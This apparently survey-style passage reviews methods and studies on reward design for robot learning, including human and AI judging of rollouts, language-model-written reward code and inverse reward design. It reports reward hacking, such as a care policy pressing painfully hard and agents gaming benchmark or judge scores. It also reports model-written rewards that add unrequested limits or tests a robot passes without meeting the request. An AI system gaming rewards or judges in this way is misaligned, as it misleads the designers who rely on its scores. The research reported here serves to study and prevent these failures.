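For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of simulated robots, most of them trained on rewards written by language models. Each clip showed one rollout, and the raters did not know which method had produced it. They used five-point scales to rate how fully the robot completed the task and how natural it looked, meaning whether it did the task the way the rater expected. They rated the simplest simulated bodies for completion only.

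| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top manipulation | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistive care | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid movement | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

(Scores and ratings run from 0 to 1.)

The last two correlations are low for opposite reasons. In assistive care, the raters were too generous because they saw a robot arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't see whether the tool touched the right spot. One policy for scratching an itch earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That is enough force to cause severe pain, but it wasn't obvious in the video. The policy scored poorly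 on a separate measure of what patients would prefer.

With humanoid movement, the video was probably a better guide than the score. The benchmark rewards an upright body moving forward, but the raters saw robots flailing, and all nine policies that earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward looked unnatural to them. Two programs that the researchers wrote by hand earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. So when a rating and a score disagree, the designer has to find out which one is wrong.

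The raters agreed more about completion (correlation 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54), though these figures come from only 24 and 17 clips that both had rated. Some disagreement about naturalness is reasonable, because an odd movement may be harmless. Before penalising one, a designer should ask what harm it does, such as wasting energy or frightening a patient, and measure that.

The raters' confidence was only a rough guide to their accuracy. Their high-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark scores, but their low-confidence ratings were no worse than their medium-confidence ones. Both raters knew the tasks well, and a newcomer would probably judge completion less accurately. However, a nurse might notice a dangerous movement that an engineer would miss.

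The problem remains when a model replaces the person. On high-scoring clips, an AI judge's ratings differed from the benchmark scores by 0.42 on average, and human raters' by about 0.23. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and the researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips.

### What to put in front of the observer

The researchers recommend giving an AI judge the quantities that determine success, such as speed when the task is about speed. People need these quantities too, so a display for the care robot could show the contact force beside the video, with a mark at the level that causes pain.

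A summary of the agent's behaviour should show the peak force as well as the average. If a robot presses with 3,000 newtons for one step and 2 newtons for the other 999, the average is about 5 newtons. Still images can also miss such a moment. The AI judge saw 20 evenly spaced frames from each rollout, which in a 1,000-step care task puts them about 50 steps apart. A dangerous press that lasts five steps has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any of them.

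The starting conditions need to vary as well. If an arm fails only when the cube is near the edge of the table, a hundred rollouts with the cube in the middle will all succeed. The designer should vary whatever will change in use, such as object positions, the patient's size or the traffic, and include unusual but possible combinations.

### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose a failure occurs independently in a fraction $q$ of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random rollouts is

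$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For a failure that occurs one time in 20, this gives:

| Rollouts watched | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Watching 59 rollouts at 30 seconds each takes about half an hour, which is tedious but possible. If the observer notices the failure only half the time it happens, they need to watch 119. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, even an observer who never misses it would need to watch about 3,000, so software has to do the searching.

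The same arithmetic applies after a revision. Even if the designer's change to the reward did nothing, there is a 36% chance that the next 20 runs will all succeed and the failure will seem to have gone. A better test is to repeat the exact starting conditions that caused the failure, and then run new ones to check that the change hasn't caused problems elsewhere.

Choosing rollouts well can save much of this work. If the agent fails on every run in one of the table's 20 zones, one run from each zone is certain to include the failure. Software can also run thousands of trials and show the designer the few with the worst outcomes. It should also show those with the highest returns, because an agent that exploits the reward will earn high returns. A few random runs are still necessary, because a problem that nobody has measured won't affect the rankings.

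Researchers have also tried picking out important moments automatically. HIGHLIGHTS, which Septon and colleagues tested, selects situations where the agent predicts very different returns for different actions. These clips helped online participants work out each agent's priorities better than randomly sampled clips did in Pac-Man, but not in a highway driving game. The method can miss faults in the reward because the agent's predictions concern only that reward. If the reward omits force, a painful press and a gentle touch can have the same predicted return.

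*ASQ-IT* (2023) lets people ask for clips of situations that interest them. To test it, researchers built faulty driving agents that switched from one policy to another when triggered, for example by being in a certain lane below another car. Eight participants searched for the fault with this tool and five with a fixed set of highlights. All had taken a course in AI or machine learning. With groups this small, only a very large difference would be convincing. Asking for clips requires some idea of what might be wrong, so the tool seems best suited to following up a suspicion.

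### Do explanations help people find faults?

Breaking down an agent's expected reward by type is among the best-supported ways to help people understand its behaviour. Septon and colleagues gave participants bars showing how much future reward of each kind an agent expected from its actions. In both games, people who saw the bars identified the agents' priorities more accurately than those who saw only video clips. Combining the bars with HIGHLIGHTS brought no overall improvement, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. Participants' confidence and satisfaction barely reflected how much the bars had helped them.

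In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 non-experts in four groups studied an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the image that influence the agent, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) cites another study in which adding saliency maps to well-chosen clips gave no benefit over the clips alone.

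Another approach is to show people what the agent expected to see. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 online participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game world that the researchers had changed, for example by moving an object. Some also saw generated images of the scene in which the agent would have acted correctly. This group identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for participants who had only the video and snapshots, and 6% for guessing. They took no longer and found the work less demanding. But the fault always lay in the environment, whereas an agent with a bad reward may do the wrong thing even when the scene matches what it expects. Participants also chose the cause from short lists.

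Showing people what the agent should have done instead has produced less encouraging results. *ACTER* (2024) tested this with 60 online participants and clips of car crashes. One group saw which earlier action to change and what to do instead, and the other saw only which action to change. On new crashes without explanations, the groups identified the right action to change about equally often (43% and 42%) and rarely knew how to correct it (17% and 19%). Yet those who had seen the alternatives reported more confidence in their understanding. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped. In *GANterfactual-RL*, altered images of game scenes helped people understand agents' strategies but didn't help them choose the right agent for a task.

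Watching the robot may not help people correct it either. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people with moderate experience of robots guided an arm by hand to correct how it carried a mug. Watching the arm's current behaviour first was no better than having no guidance, and participants often misidentified what was wrong. When the robot named the neglected aim, such as staying away from a laptop, their corrections improved the learned reward slightly, but only if the algorithm assumed that they had concentrated on that aim. Without that assumption, the reward got slightly worse. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right aim, which a real system could not guarantee. Five participants preferred the explanation and five preferred to watch.

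A structured routine may help people learn more from the behaviour they observe. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the after-action review, a US Army debriefing method, for people assessing an AI agent. Participants who knew the type of game found more of the agent's faults and raised fewer false alarms with the routine than without it. The researchers suggest that labelling the problems may have helped participants see a pattern behind individual mistakes. Seeing such patterns is useful for revising a reward, because the designer has to move from one bad run to a rule that would prevent others like it.

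None of these experiments asked lay people to find a faulty reward term, change it and train the agent again. A tool for this could show a good run next to the agent's run, along with how much each term contributes to the difference in return. It could also have designers predict what the agent will do before they watch a new rollout. Wrong predictions would reveal misplaced confidence before designers act on it.

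## Revising reward code with a language model

A language model can write the reward as a short program and rewrite it in response to comments in ordinary language, so a person who can say what is wrong with a rollout no longer has to work out how to change the reward. The person describes the task, the model drafts one or more rewards, and a learning algorithm trains an agent on each. A person or another model then judges the rollouts, and the language model revises the code.

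*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* includes the instructions given to its language model. In each round after the first, the model receives the task, a list of the variables available in the game, the latest reward code, the total that each reward term earned at intervals during training, and a person's comments on the agent's behaviour. The model describes its proposed changes in words before it writes the new code. It may change a weight or rewrite, remove or add a term, but it is told to make few changes at a time because many at once can have unexpected results.

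### From a complaint to a changed term

Suppose the robot arm from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gets 5 points each time the cube reaches the target height and 0.1 points for each step the cube spends there. A person complains that the arm drops the cube right after lifting it. A run lasts 200 steps, and lifting the cube takes 20 steps. The arm can lift and drop the cube ten times, or lift it once and keep it at the target height for 181 steps.

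| Change to the reward | Return for lifting and dropping | Return for lifting and holding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 23.1 |
| Holding earns 0.2 per step | 52 | 41.2 |
| Holding earns 0.3 per step | 53 | 59.3 |
| Only the first lift earns 5 | 6 | 23.1 |

The totals for each term show the cause. The arm earned 50 points from lifting and only 1 from holding. Dropping the cube still earns more after the reward for holding is doubled, a natural response to the complaint. Tripling it works, and so does rewarding only the first lift. A person who sees only the model's summary, "increased the reward for holding", can't tell whether the increase was large enough. Software could check this before the next round of training by calculating the return of both runs under the new reward.

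Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trace a real revision. They wanted a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The robot leaned on the package and pushed it with its torso. A model that can interpret video gave it 0.5 out of 1 for placing both hands on the package, and concluded that the reward for moving the package had outweighed the reward for touching it. The revised code multiplies the reward for forward movement by the weaker of the two hand contacts:

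$$r_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{progress}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

If contact is 1 for a firm hand and 0 for no hand, a robot that pushes with one hand now earns nothing for moving the package. Raising the weight on contact might not have been enough, because when the terms are added, the robot can make up for poor contact by moving the package faster. The robot was delivering the package every time within two rounds, and its score for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the later rounds. Another AI model gave that score, so it isn't direct evidence of what people would think.

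### Who judges the rollouts

*Eureka*, the system by Ma and colleagues, uses a benchmark score to choose the best reward in each round. The language model then receives that score and a record of how each reward term changed during training. *Eureka* therefore works only if someone has already programmed the true performance measure, $F$.

The interactive version of Text2Reward (Xie et al., 2024) relies on a person's comments instead. The person watches videos of the trained agent and says what to change in their own words. The system trains an agent on only one reward function per round, so the person has no alternatives to compare.

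REvolve, by Hazra and colleagues, uses human preferences to revise rewards for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure. People choose between pairs of videos, and the system uses their choices to give each reward an Elo rating, as in chess. The language model then alters highly rated rewards or combines two of them, taking people's comments into account. Because REvolve keeps many rewards, a good idea can survive even if the top-rated reward in a round lacks it.

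Reward Design Agent uses a vision model for evaluation. It splits the instruction into steps, scores the videos on each step and explains the scores. When Lee and colleagues added video analysis to a version of Eureka on two difficult tasks, the average score for following instructions rose from 0.35 to 0.82, and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83. Across four humanoid tasks, the full Reward Design Agent followed instructions better than Eureka (0.70 against 0.47) but succeeded less often (0.42 against 0.52). Eureka sometimes got a package to its goal by throwing it.

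Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, also use a video model, but their system records each attempt's reward, what the change was meant to achieve and what the agent did. If a revision makes things worse, the system can return to an earlier reward and try a different change. Without this record, the average score for following instructions on three walking styles fell from 3.98 to 2.80 out of 5. Removing the video feedback as well reduced it to 1.84. The researchers measured variation between test runs of one chosen policy, not between repeated searches, so luck may account for part of these gaps.

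In the Gran Turismo system, an AI model compares the trained agents and picks the best, and a person comments only on that one. The person doesn't have to watch every agent, but never sees any that the model wrongly rejected.

### What people added

The Gran Turismo researchers tested how much the human comments contributed. They gave the system a deliberately vague aim, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, and ran it ten times for four rounds each. One researcher wrote all the comments. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time colliding with other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five agents trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

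| Version | Valid agents | Agents that finished higher than the experts' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, five trained, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, five trained, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The drop from ten valid agents to three is very unlikely to be chance, whereas the drop from ten to eight easily could be. However, the researchers had told the commenting model to describe the agent objectively, without saying whether its behaviour was good or bad, while the human was free to criticise. Part of the difference may therefore come from the kind of comment rather than from who wrote it.

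In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues came closer to studying ordinary users. They hired people through Upwork, a website for freelancers, to watch videos of a simulated robot arm and ask for changes in their own words. The 116 requests came in 35 sequences of two to four. Some were vague or depended on earlier ones, such as "no, get it to the center". One model interpreted each request using the earlier ones and images of the robot. It then broke the task into stages, and another model wrote the reward. After training, the person chose the best of several videos.

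People were more satisfied after 86% of the requests. The share was 90% in the first round, 80% in the second and third, and 89.5% in the fourth, so the system still worked fairly well as requests accumulated. But people could change their minds about the task between rounds, for example by asking for a stack of cubes and then for a line. The results therefore show that the system could follow new requests, but not that repeated revisions brought a reward closer to one fixed aim.

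ROSETTA satisfied people more than Eureka and Text2Reward did when a request changed the task, but all three did about equally well when the person was correcting how the robot did the same task. Each system had only one round per request, although Eureka and Text2Reward were built to refine a fixed goal over several rounds.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that the success rate was a poor substitute for asking the person. Only 66% of the videos people chose came from the policy with the highest success rate. In one case, a person asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin, and preferred a robot that pushed gently and never succeeded over robots that picked the ball up and put it in the right place. The model had written the test for success along with the reward, so a robot could pass without doing the part of the request that mattered most to the person.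 A model could also get a high success rate without acting on the request at all, by leaving an easy old goal almost unchanged.

After the revisions had finished, human raters compared ROOT's final videos with those of other systems for three walking styles. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% (barely above chance) to 63% of the comparisons. The paper doesn't give the number of raters or their background.

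### Which parts of the process help

Each system came with its own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore tested six methods on the same simulated robot tasks, with the same language model writing every reward. Five methods ran for five rounds of eight rewards, training 40 policies in each search. The sixth, CARD, writes one reward at a time and trained only four policies. It did worse, but by less than the tenfold difference in training might suggest.

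REvolve performed best overall, falling behind Reward Design Agent only on the humanoid tasks. The other methods were hard to rank. The version of REvolve tested here ranked rewards with the benchmarks' own measures instead of human preferences, so its results don't show that human preferences are the best way to judge rewards. Its advantage probably came from maintaining many rewards at once or from how it combined them.

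The researchers then tried 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four exchanges instead of fewer
- summarising the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping the version of the agent, from any point in training, that earned the highest return under its own reward

Even if none of the 30 choices had a real effect, almost one on average would seem to help, so one of the four may be a fluke. The benefit of a longer history fits the results from ROOT. Choosing the agent with the highest return is riskier, because if the reward is faulty, that agent may be the one that exploits it best. Separate feedback on each term, the environment's source code and general tips on reward design had no clear benefit.

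Starting from Reward Design Agent, the researchers tried 24 combinations of a few simple choices and arrived at two new methods, which ranked first and second across all the tasks. The second used no benchmark score during its search. This is encouraging for people with new tasks, who have no such score, although the method still relied on a vision model to judge the results.

### Why later rounds achieve less

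Performance improved less with each round. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure. The Gran Turismo results are consistent with this explanation. All 200 rewards produced by the main version of that system had terms for collisions, leaving the track and making progress, and 91% also penalised jerky driving. When the researchers adjusted the weights to match a very successful reward, the average correlation between the rewards became almost perfect.

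The revised rewards also didn't move closer to the ones experts had written for the benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured this with a distance that is 0 when two rewards favour the same behaviour and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On ten table-top tasks with four methods, the distance from the experts' reward fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. Closeness to the experts' reward had almost no relation to performance, so a revision can produce a better agent without recovering the reward an expert would have written.

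More rounds of feedback still help when the task is hard. The researchers gave Eureka 16 attempts and varied how many it made before receiving feedback. On seven of the ten tasks, this made little difference. On the other three, making all 16 attempts at once gave the worst results. A person who has to comment after each round may do best to begin with many different rewards and save the extra rounds for problems that remain. Once the reward terms seem right, preference queries could set their weights more systematically than further requests to the model.

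### Reasons to delegate the code

A language model lets people revise a reward without writing code or knowing how rewards add up. Someone can ask for "smoother movement" without knowing that the program might measure this as changes in joint speed. The model can also try many rewards at once. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of rewards per round from one to eight in tests on two tasks, the success rate rose from 0.20 to 1.00. But each extra reward requires another training run, so this gain takes a lot of computation.

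The resulting agents often do better than agents trained on hand-written rewards. On 12 table-top tasks, the benchmark's hand-written rewards gave an average success rate of 0.74, compared with 0.87 for Eureka and 0.90 for Reward Design Agent. Specialists wrote those hand-written rewards, so a newcomer might gain even more. But the benchmarks are public, and the language models may have learned something about them before the tests, which would not help a doctor with a new task.

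### Code that the person can't check

People who rely on a model to write a reward usually can't check the code. Srivastava and colleagues had roboticists judge whether each program matched the request, because their hired participants judged only the videos. Participants in Rani and colleagues' experiment could read simple reward tables, but a program with conditions, products and distances is much harder to follow. Someone who approves a reward because one video looks good may also approve a term that causes trouble only in situations the video didn't show.

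Each new reward builds on the last, and Srivastava and colleagues found that mistakes from earlier steps sometimes carried over into later rewards. A program could reduce this risk by listing what earns and loses points, and by showing which behaviour each revision rewards more or less than before. The list has to come from running the code on example trajectories, since a model's description of its own code might repeat the misunderstanding behind the error.

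### Filling the gaps by guessing

Requests leave out most of what a reward needs, so the model has to fill in the missing details. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward that a model wrote for a simulated walking robot. The reward correctly included forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but it also penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although the task allowed both. The researchers deliberately left that reward unrevised. A person watching the robot might have noticed that it walked slowly, but would have had no reason to suspect that the model had added a speed limit.

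The available variables limit what the model can write. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that generated code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour when those variables leave out something important. If a care robot's simulator doesn't record where the robot presses on a patient, someone has to add that measurement before the model can write a reward that protects a sore arm, however the request is worded. The Gran Turismo researchers, whose model never saw the game's source code, still took care to name and explain the variables they gave it.

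Another way to limit guessing is to let the model change only part of the reward. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, consider a health programme that already has a carefully designed objective for deciding which patients to call. A manager might now want to give older patients slightly more priority. Their system keeps the original reward and adds a term based on the patient's characteristics:

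$$R = R_{\text{base}} + R_h(z)$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ is the existing reward, $z$ describes the patient, and the language model writes and revises $R_h$. The manager never has to choose a weight, but the size of the added term acts as one. If the benefit of a call ranges from 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.1 for older patients affects only close decisions, while a bonus of 2 puts every older patient ahead of every younger one. The word "slightly" doesn't specify which value between these extremes to use.

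The manager can judge the consequences of the bonus more easily than the bonus itself. In one example from Xiong and Tambe, a revision reduced the programme's main measure of benefit from 82.4 to 80.7 and raised coverage of the preferred group from 22.0% to 27.5%. In their system, a language model compares the two results and suggests the next change. It would be safer to show the manager both changes and ask whether the gain in coverage is worth the loss in benefit, because the original request left that value judgement open.

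### When the search exploits the judge

If a model judges the results, its mistakes influence which reward is kept and what the next revision tries to fix. Sadikoglu and colleagues found an example of such mistakes in their final tests. One method's agent had a task accuracy of 0% when asked to make a four-legged robot trot, yet a panel of three AI models gave it 3.94 out of 5 for following the instruction. For another gait, it scored 4.17 with an accuracy of 7.5%. The robot evidently looked convincing to the panel even though its legs didn't move in the right pattern.

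The ability to try many rewards is one of the main attractions of delegation, but it also makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose a judge gives full marks to one in 20 bad policies. If a search trains 40 bad policies and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets full marks. The system will then keep that policy and build on its reward.

Better information can improve a model's judgments. The Gran Turismo judge's agreement with human experts fell from 74% to 71% without the video, and to 63% without the driving data. But two models can miss the same problems, so a second model can't replace a person who checks some of the winners, some of the rejected agents and any case where the judge and the measurements disagree.

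### What the person still has to supply

The person still has to explain what the task is for, which outcomes are unacceptable and how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another. They also have to notice when an agent does what they asked for but not what they wanted. Useful comments describe the behaviour and why it matters. For example, "It drops the cube, and I need it held for two seconds" is more informative than "hold it better". The person doesn't have to suggest a weight, and a suggestion might be misleading if the fault is in another term.

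Someone with technical knowledge usually still has to provide the simulator, the variables and a working learning setup. A specialist could do this once, after which non-experts would make the revisions.

No study here clearly tested that arrangement with lay designers who pursued one aim of their own from the first reward to the last. In the Gran Turismo study, a researcher provided the comments, and the people who checked the AI judge knew the game. ROSETTA comes closest, because its participants asked for changes over several rounds and chose between the results. But they were hired through a freelance website and may have had technical training, and the researchers had already provided the robot, the simulator and the initial reward.

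## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was meant

A reward that worked in a designer's tests may fail in situations the tests left out, but an agent normally maximises the written reward everywhere. A program can instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant. It assumes that the designer wanted good behaviour in the tests, works out which other rewards fit that evidence, and has the agent act cautiously where those rewards differ.

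Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a method. A designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind and writes down weights $\tilde{w}$ that make the agent behave well in a test environment $M$. The method works backwards from $\tilde{w}$ to $w^*$, using a model of how designers choose:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^{*}, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*} \cdot x(\tau)\right]\right)$$

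Here $x(\tau)$ lists the outcome measures of the trajectory that the agent follows in $M$ when it maximises the written reward. The better that trajectory is by the designer's true standard, the more likely the designer is to write $\tilde{w}$. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, M) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w, M)\, P(w)$$

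*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the calculation takes as known the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have written, and how the agent would behave under each.

### A park robot in winter

Suppose a designer writes a reward in summer for a robot that delivers parcels across a park. The reward subtracts 1 point for each square of path the robot crosses and 3 for each square of grass. The designer doesn't think about ice, so the reward subtracts nothing for it. On the test map, the robot can follow 6 squares of path or cut across 3 squares of grass. It takes the path, as the designer wants.

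The program has four candidates for the true reward. For simplicity, assume that half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to one route and half to the other, and that $\beta$ is 1.

| Possible true costs | Return for the path | Return for the grass | Chance of writing a reward that leads to the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass 3, ice 0 | -6 | -9 | 95% |
| Grass 3, ice 20 | -6 | -9 | 95% |
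| Grass 1, ice 0 | -6 | -3 | 5% |
| Grass 1, ice 20 | -6 | -3 | 5% |

The test makes a grass penalty of 3 about 20 times as likely as a penalty of 1. It provides no information about ice, because the map had none. If the program assigned a 5% probability to an ice penalty of 20 before the test, that probability stays at 5%.

In winter, the robot can reach a door by crossing 8 squares of path, or 2 squares of path and 2 of ice. The written reward gives -8 for the first route and -2 for the second, so a robot that follows it crosses the ice. Averaging over the possible rewards doesn't prevent this. With a 5% chance that ice gives -20 per square, the icy route has an average return of -4, which is still better than -8.

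Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore judge each route by its worst return across a sample of plausible rewards. The icy route's worst return is -42 and the path's is -8, so the robot takes the path. They acknowledge that this caution also makes the robot avoid new things that are good. If the park had laid a safe new shortcut instead, the robot might not use it.

The worst case also depends on the baseline that scores are measured against. Suppose the program measured every route against the icy one. The icy route would then score 0 under every reward, while the path would score -6 if ice were harmless and +34 if it were dangerous. The path would have the lower worst score, so the robot would cross the ice. In the paper's experiments, the best baseline was typical behaviour in the original environment. In the park, that baseline again favours the path.

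The experiments used simulated maps with lava in place of ice. Robots that inferred the possible rewards and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw sensor readings. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. These results show that the inference can work when the designer forgets something. No people took part, so the experiments don't show how often real designers make this kind of mistake.

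### Writing a separate reward for each environment

Writing one reward for many environments is frustrating because a change that fixes behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and had a program combine them.

Suppose the park robot's designer has another map, where the path takes 12 squares and the grass shortcut takes 3, and wants the robot to use the shortcut there. A grass cost above 2 works on the original map, and a cost below 4 works on the new one. Working on one map at a time, the designer might write 10 for the original and 1 for the new map. Each value fails on the other map. Their average, 5.5, fails on the new map, because three squares of grass would cost 16.5 and the path only 12.

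The program instead asks which true reward would explain both choices:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Under the same simple assumptions as before, the most probable grass penalty is 3, which works on both maps. The robot plans with the average of all the possible rewards, in which the grass penalty is also about 3, so the designer never had to find a number that worked on every map.

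Ratner and colleagues tested this on 30 people with grid maps and on 60 people with a simulated robot arm that had to keep away from a person and a vase. They recruited them through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so most were probably not specialists. Participants set the weights with sliders, either for all environments together or for each separately. In the arm study, they could simulate the new movement after each change, which makes that study some of the most direct evidence on how lay people revise a reward while watching its effects.

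Across the two studies, separate design took 51% less time on average, and participants rated it much easier. It also led to 70% less regret (the true return lost by not acting on the true reward) in environments that participants hadn't seen. Separate design still led to less regret when the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the rewards people had written for all environments together, so the advantage didn't come only from the inference.

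The size of the benefit depends on the environments. In follow-up studies on grids with five types of terrain, separate design helped most when each map contained three or four types. With only two, the trade-off was easy with either method, and with all five, each map was about as hard as the whole problem. Separate design saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although it still gave lower regret.

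An easy map can also provide poor evidence. When many sets of weights produce the right behaviour, a person finds one quickly, but the program can't determine which set is closest to the true weights. Ratner and colleagues found that maps with fewer acceptable rewards led to lower regret.

As in the study by Rani and colleagues, participants saw the behaviour they had to produce, so they didn't have to decide what the robot should do.

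### Finding environments where the reward may fail

Designers usually discover a fault in a reward function when they happen to encounter a situation that exposes it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for such situations during development. The designer writes a reward, the program infers what the true reward might be and proposes a new environment, and the designer revises the reward after seeing what the agent does there.

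The program proposes the environment expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose it has narrowed the park robot's grass cost to between 2 and 4. A map with 30 squares of path and 3 of grass would be useless, since the robot should take the shortcut at any of these costs. A map with 9 squares of path and 3 of grass is informative, because the best route changes when the cost passes 3. An icy map is informative too, and it would show the designer a robot about to cross the ice.

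The method tends to find failures without searching for them directly, because where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, the current reward has a good chance of leading to the wrong behaviour. In simulations of a car changing lanes, the method improved the reward faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the closest obstacles and cars. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a nearly empty road where two other cars were enough to make the agent crash.

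He and Dragan also tested the method on 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised rewards over four rounds. The environments it proposed led to rewards with fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the track, than environments chosen in the other two ways. Some of the proposed environments exposed near misses that a designer searching only for broken rules would have overlooked, because they broke none of the seven rules the researchers used to count violations.

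The experts knew a lot about robots, so the study doesn't show whether a newcomer could use the same environments to fix a reward. But seeing a failure is probably at least as useful to someone who can't predict one from the weights. Instead of changing the weights, a newcomer could also watch the proposed case and say which behaviour is better. *CRED* (2026) designs environments for such preference queries and includes a study with 25 people from a university campus.

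The program can only propose environments that the simulator can represent, so it can't propose an icy map if nobody has included ice. It also has to work out the best behaviour for every possible reward in every candidate environment. With 500 rewards and 100 environments, that means 50,000 planning problems before each suggestion. This may be manageable for a simple car simulator, but not if every problem requires days of reinforcement learning. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method with reinforcement learning efficiently.

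### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Another approach keeps the written reward and learns a correction from people's preferences. In Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the corrected reward is

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{written}} + g$$

where a neural network learns the correction $g$ for each step. In every round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of how people do the task. The person says which run in each pair is better.

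Take the car that earned a higher return by stopping on the ramp than by merging. If a person prefers merging, the program could raise the return for merging or lower the one for stopping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some bad behaviour. Their training objective is

$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}}(R_{\text{written}} + g) + \lambda_1 L^{+}(g) + \lambda_2 L^{-}(g)$$

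$L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the corrected reward fits the preferences. $L^{+}$ penalizes corrections to runs that the written reward already ranks correctly. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, $L^{-}$ penalizes changes to the preferred run's reward, so that most of the correction applies to the other run. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the program collects more pairs that the written reward ranks correctly, which lets the preferences override the assumptions behind $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$.

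A choice between four options shows why this can save comparisons:

| Option | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B (chosen by the reference policy) | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 5 |

The agent chooses A, the person prefers B, and the program lowers the reward for A below 3. The agent then chooses C, the best option. One comparison was enough because the written reward was too high for A but correctly ranked C above the remaining options. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in a case like this with $n$ options, comparing random pairs would take $n/2$ comparisons on average to find the mistake.

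But suppose the true value of D were 12. The person would prefer C to B, as the reward predicts, so the program would make no further correction and the agent would never try D. The researchers describe a version with extra exploration for such cases, but they couldn't use it in their experiments because the calculation is too hard for complex tasks.

They tested the method on four tasks: highway driving, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and a small garden where a robot waters tomatoes. After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better agents than any alternative on three tasks, and on the highway it matched a reward learned from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four. Its performance was also steadier on every task except insulin dosing. In the garden, the reward learned from scratch still favored standing on a tomato square after 1,800 preferences, so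 the robot stayed on one tomato instead of watering them all.

Even the reduced number of preferences is large. Each round used 361 comparisons for the garden and the highway, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. At ten seconds each, a person would need an hour for 361 and more than 17 hours for 6,241. Rating runs one at a time could reduce this work. The 361 comparisons come from pairing 19 of the agent's runs with 19 of the reference policy's, so a person could rate those 38 runs and the program could work out most of the comparisons from the ratings.

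A computer made all the comparisons in these experiments, using the true reward with some random error. A real person would have to judge very long runs, such as insulin records of 1,920 steps, and would need a summary of the outcomes. The reference policy doesn't have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well, apparently because it only had to behave differently from the agent.

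### When the designer is wrong about the world

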